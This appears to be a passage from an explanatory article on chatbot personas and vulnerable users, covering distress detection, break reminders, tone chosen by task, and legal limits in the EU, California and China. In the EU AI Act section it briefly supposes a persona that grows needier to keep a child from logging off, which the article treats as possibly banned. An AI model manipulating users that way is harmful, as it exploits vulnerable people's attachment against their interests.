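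Age has practical advantages over psychological traits because it has a definite value, changes predictably, and can be proved. Adults whom OpenAI's age prediction wrongly places in the under-18 group can verify their age to correct the error, but people wrongly classified as lonely have no document that proves otherwise. Age is still only a rough guide to vulnerability, and a tier for under-18s doesn't help a 40-year-old who has become dependent on a chatbot.

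Distress is closer to what a company wants to prevent, but it is rare enough to make false alarms a serious problem. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, or 1,500 people in every million. A detector that found 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 incorrectly, so about 12% of its flags would be right. Across 1.2 billion users, it would wrongly flag about 12 million people.

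The response to a flag should therefore do little harm to someone who didn't need it. Switching to a cold persona is a poor choice because it could hurt a distressed person and puzzle everyone else. The assistant could keep a kind tone but stop claiming to miss the user, and mention friends or professional help where that fits the conversation. Simulated feelings added little trust in the Gemini 2.0 experiment, so a kind persona without them might suit most users anyway. If so, the company wouldn't need a detector to decide who gets it.

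Suicidal messages need different treatment because missing one may lead to a death, while a false alarm usually leads only to an unnecessary mention of a helpline. It makes sense to respond even to weak evidence, in every persona, as part of the fixed safety rules. A user who has chosen the Cynical style should get the same crisis response as one who has chosen Friendly.

Users can also set limits for themselves. Anthropic's *Set break reminders and quiet hours* describes optional controls that remind people when they have used Claude for a chosen amount of time, or when they open it during hours they had set aside for something else. Anthropic has also added a dashboard that shows people how they use Claude and includes questions such as what they want to keep doing themselves. None of these features requires diagnosing the user. But users can dismiss every reminder, and people who are losing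 control of their use may be the least likely to set one up. A reminder that is on by default would reach more of them, but it would also annoy people using Claude for a long day's work.

### One persona that changes with the task

An assistant can also vary its tone without knowing anything about the user. ChatGPT already does this to some extent. Even with the Friendly personality selected, a request for code to calculate shipping costs should produce ordinary, functional code without the usual chatty reflections. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, uses a system prompt for software engineering as its default style, and users can select other styles. Anthropic says these styles change how Claude responds, not what it knows.

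Microsoft has made a similar division with Mico. In August 2026 it began removing the character from ordinary voice conversations with Copilot, and Mico now works as a tutor in the Learn Live feature. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features* says this is because tutoring gives Mico more to react to. An expressive character may well help someone practise Spanish but add little when they want a train time. Users who had customized Mico lost the look they had chosen.

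This design avoids most of the privacy problems, and the company can test it on the same questions for everyone. But the evidence for it is mixed. Shi and colleagues tested it on three small models, and it made only one of them more honest under pressure than the original.

Requests don't always fit one category. Someone might ask for a formal resignation letter and mention that they haven't slept for a week. A good reply would include a formal letter and show some concern for the person, so a single tone wouldn't suit the whole reply. Rules that set the tone by task also don't account for differences between users. If two people want opposite manners for the same request, the system needs a setting or some knowledge of the user to satisfy both.

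The task can set the starting tone, and the user can then adjust it. For a medical question, a company might allow a wide range of warmth but require the same warnings in every version.

### Legal limits

Legal requirements differ greatly between a setting the user chooses and a hidden profile the system infers. Choosing a warmer tone gives the company little sensitive information. But if the system infers that a user is lonely or depressed, the company may need the user's explicit permission, and may break the law if it exploits that inference.

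Since February 2, 2025, the EU AI Act has banned companies from offering or using AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies if the aim or effect is to materially distort behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban would not cover a plainer persona for children, but it could cover a persona that became needier when it detected that a child was about to log off, if significant harm was likely.

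The Act's list doesn't name loneliness or attachment anxiety. A mental health condition might count as a disability, but many lonely people have no such condition. A separate ban on manipulative and deceptive techniques protects people whether or not they belong to a listed group, though it also applies only when there is significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it. The Act also prohibits systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as voice, in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A company that wanted its office assistant to soften its tone when an employee sounded upset would have to consider that ban. The ban doesn't cover inferring the same mood from typed words, because ordinary text isn't biometric data.

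The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, applies to the profile itself. It defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, including their health, preferences and behaviour. Companies need a legal basis for profiling and must tell people about it, and people can ask to see their data. Health data has stronger protection, and companies need explicit consent to use it unless one of a few exceptions applies. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that information can have this stronger protection even if it reveals something sensitive only indirectly. A label such as "probably depressed" would therefore very likely count, even if the user never mentioned depression. It is less clear whether a score for the desire to connect would.

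This requirement applies even when the intentions are good. The exception for protecting someone's life covers only people who are physically or legally unable to consent, and most chatbot users are able to. The regulation also restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A change of tone probably doesn't have such an effect, but shutting an adult out of a service they depend on might. Google doesn't offer Personal Intelligence in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It gives no reason on its product page, but data protection law is a plausible one.

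California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers systems that give adaptive, humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs across repeated conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service. A general assistant with a warm persona and a long memory could arguably qualify, so a company's choice of persona may affect which rules it has to follow.

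SB 243 requires chatbot operators to disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. If operators know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law sets minimum protections and doesn't require companies to screen adults for psychological traits.

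China regulates humanlike services more directly. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules in December 2025 and final measures in 2026, effective July 15. The draft covered AI services that simulate human personality and interact emotionally with users. It called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use and for a guardian's consent before a minor could use an emotional companion. It also called for providers to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and to intervene when they found extreme emotions or addiction. A company would generally need each user's explicit consent to run such an assessment in the EU if the results revealed something about the user's mental health.
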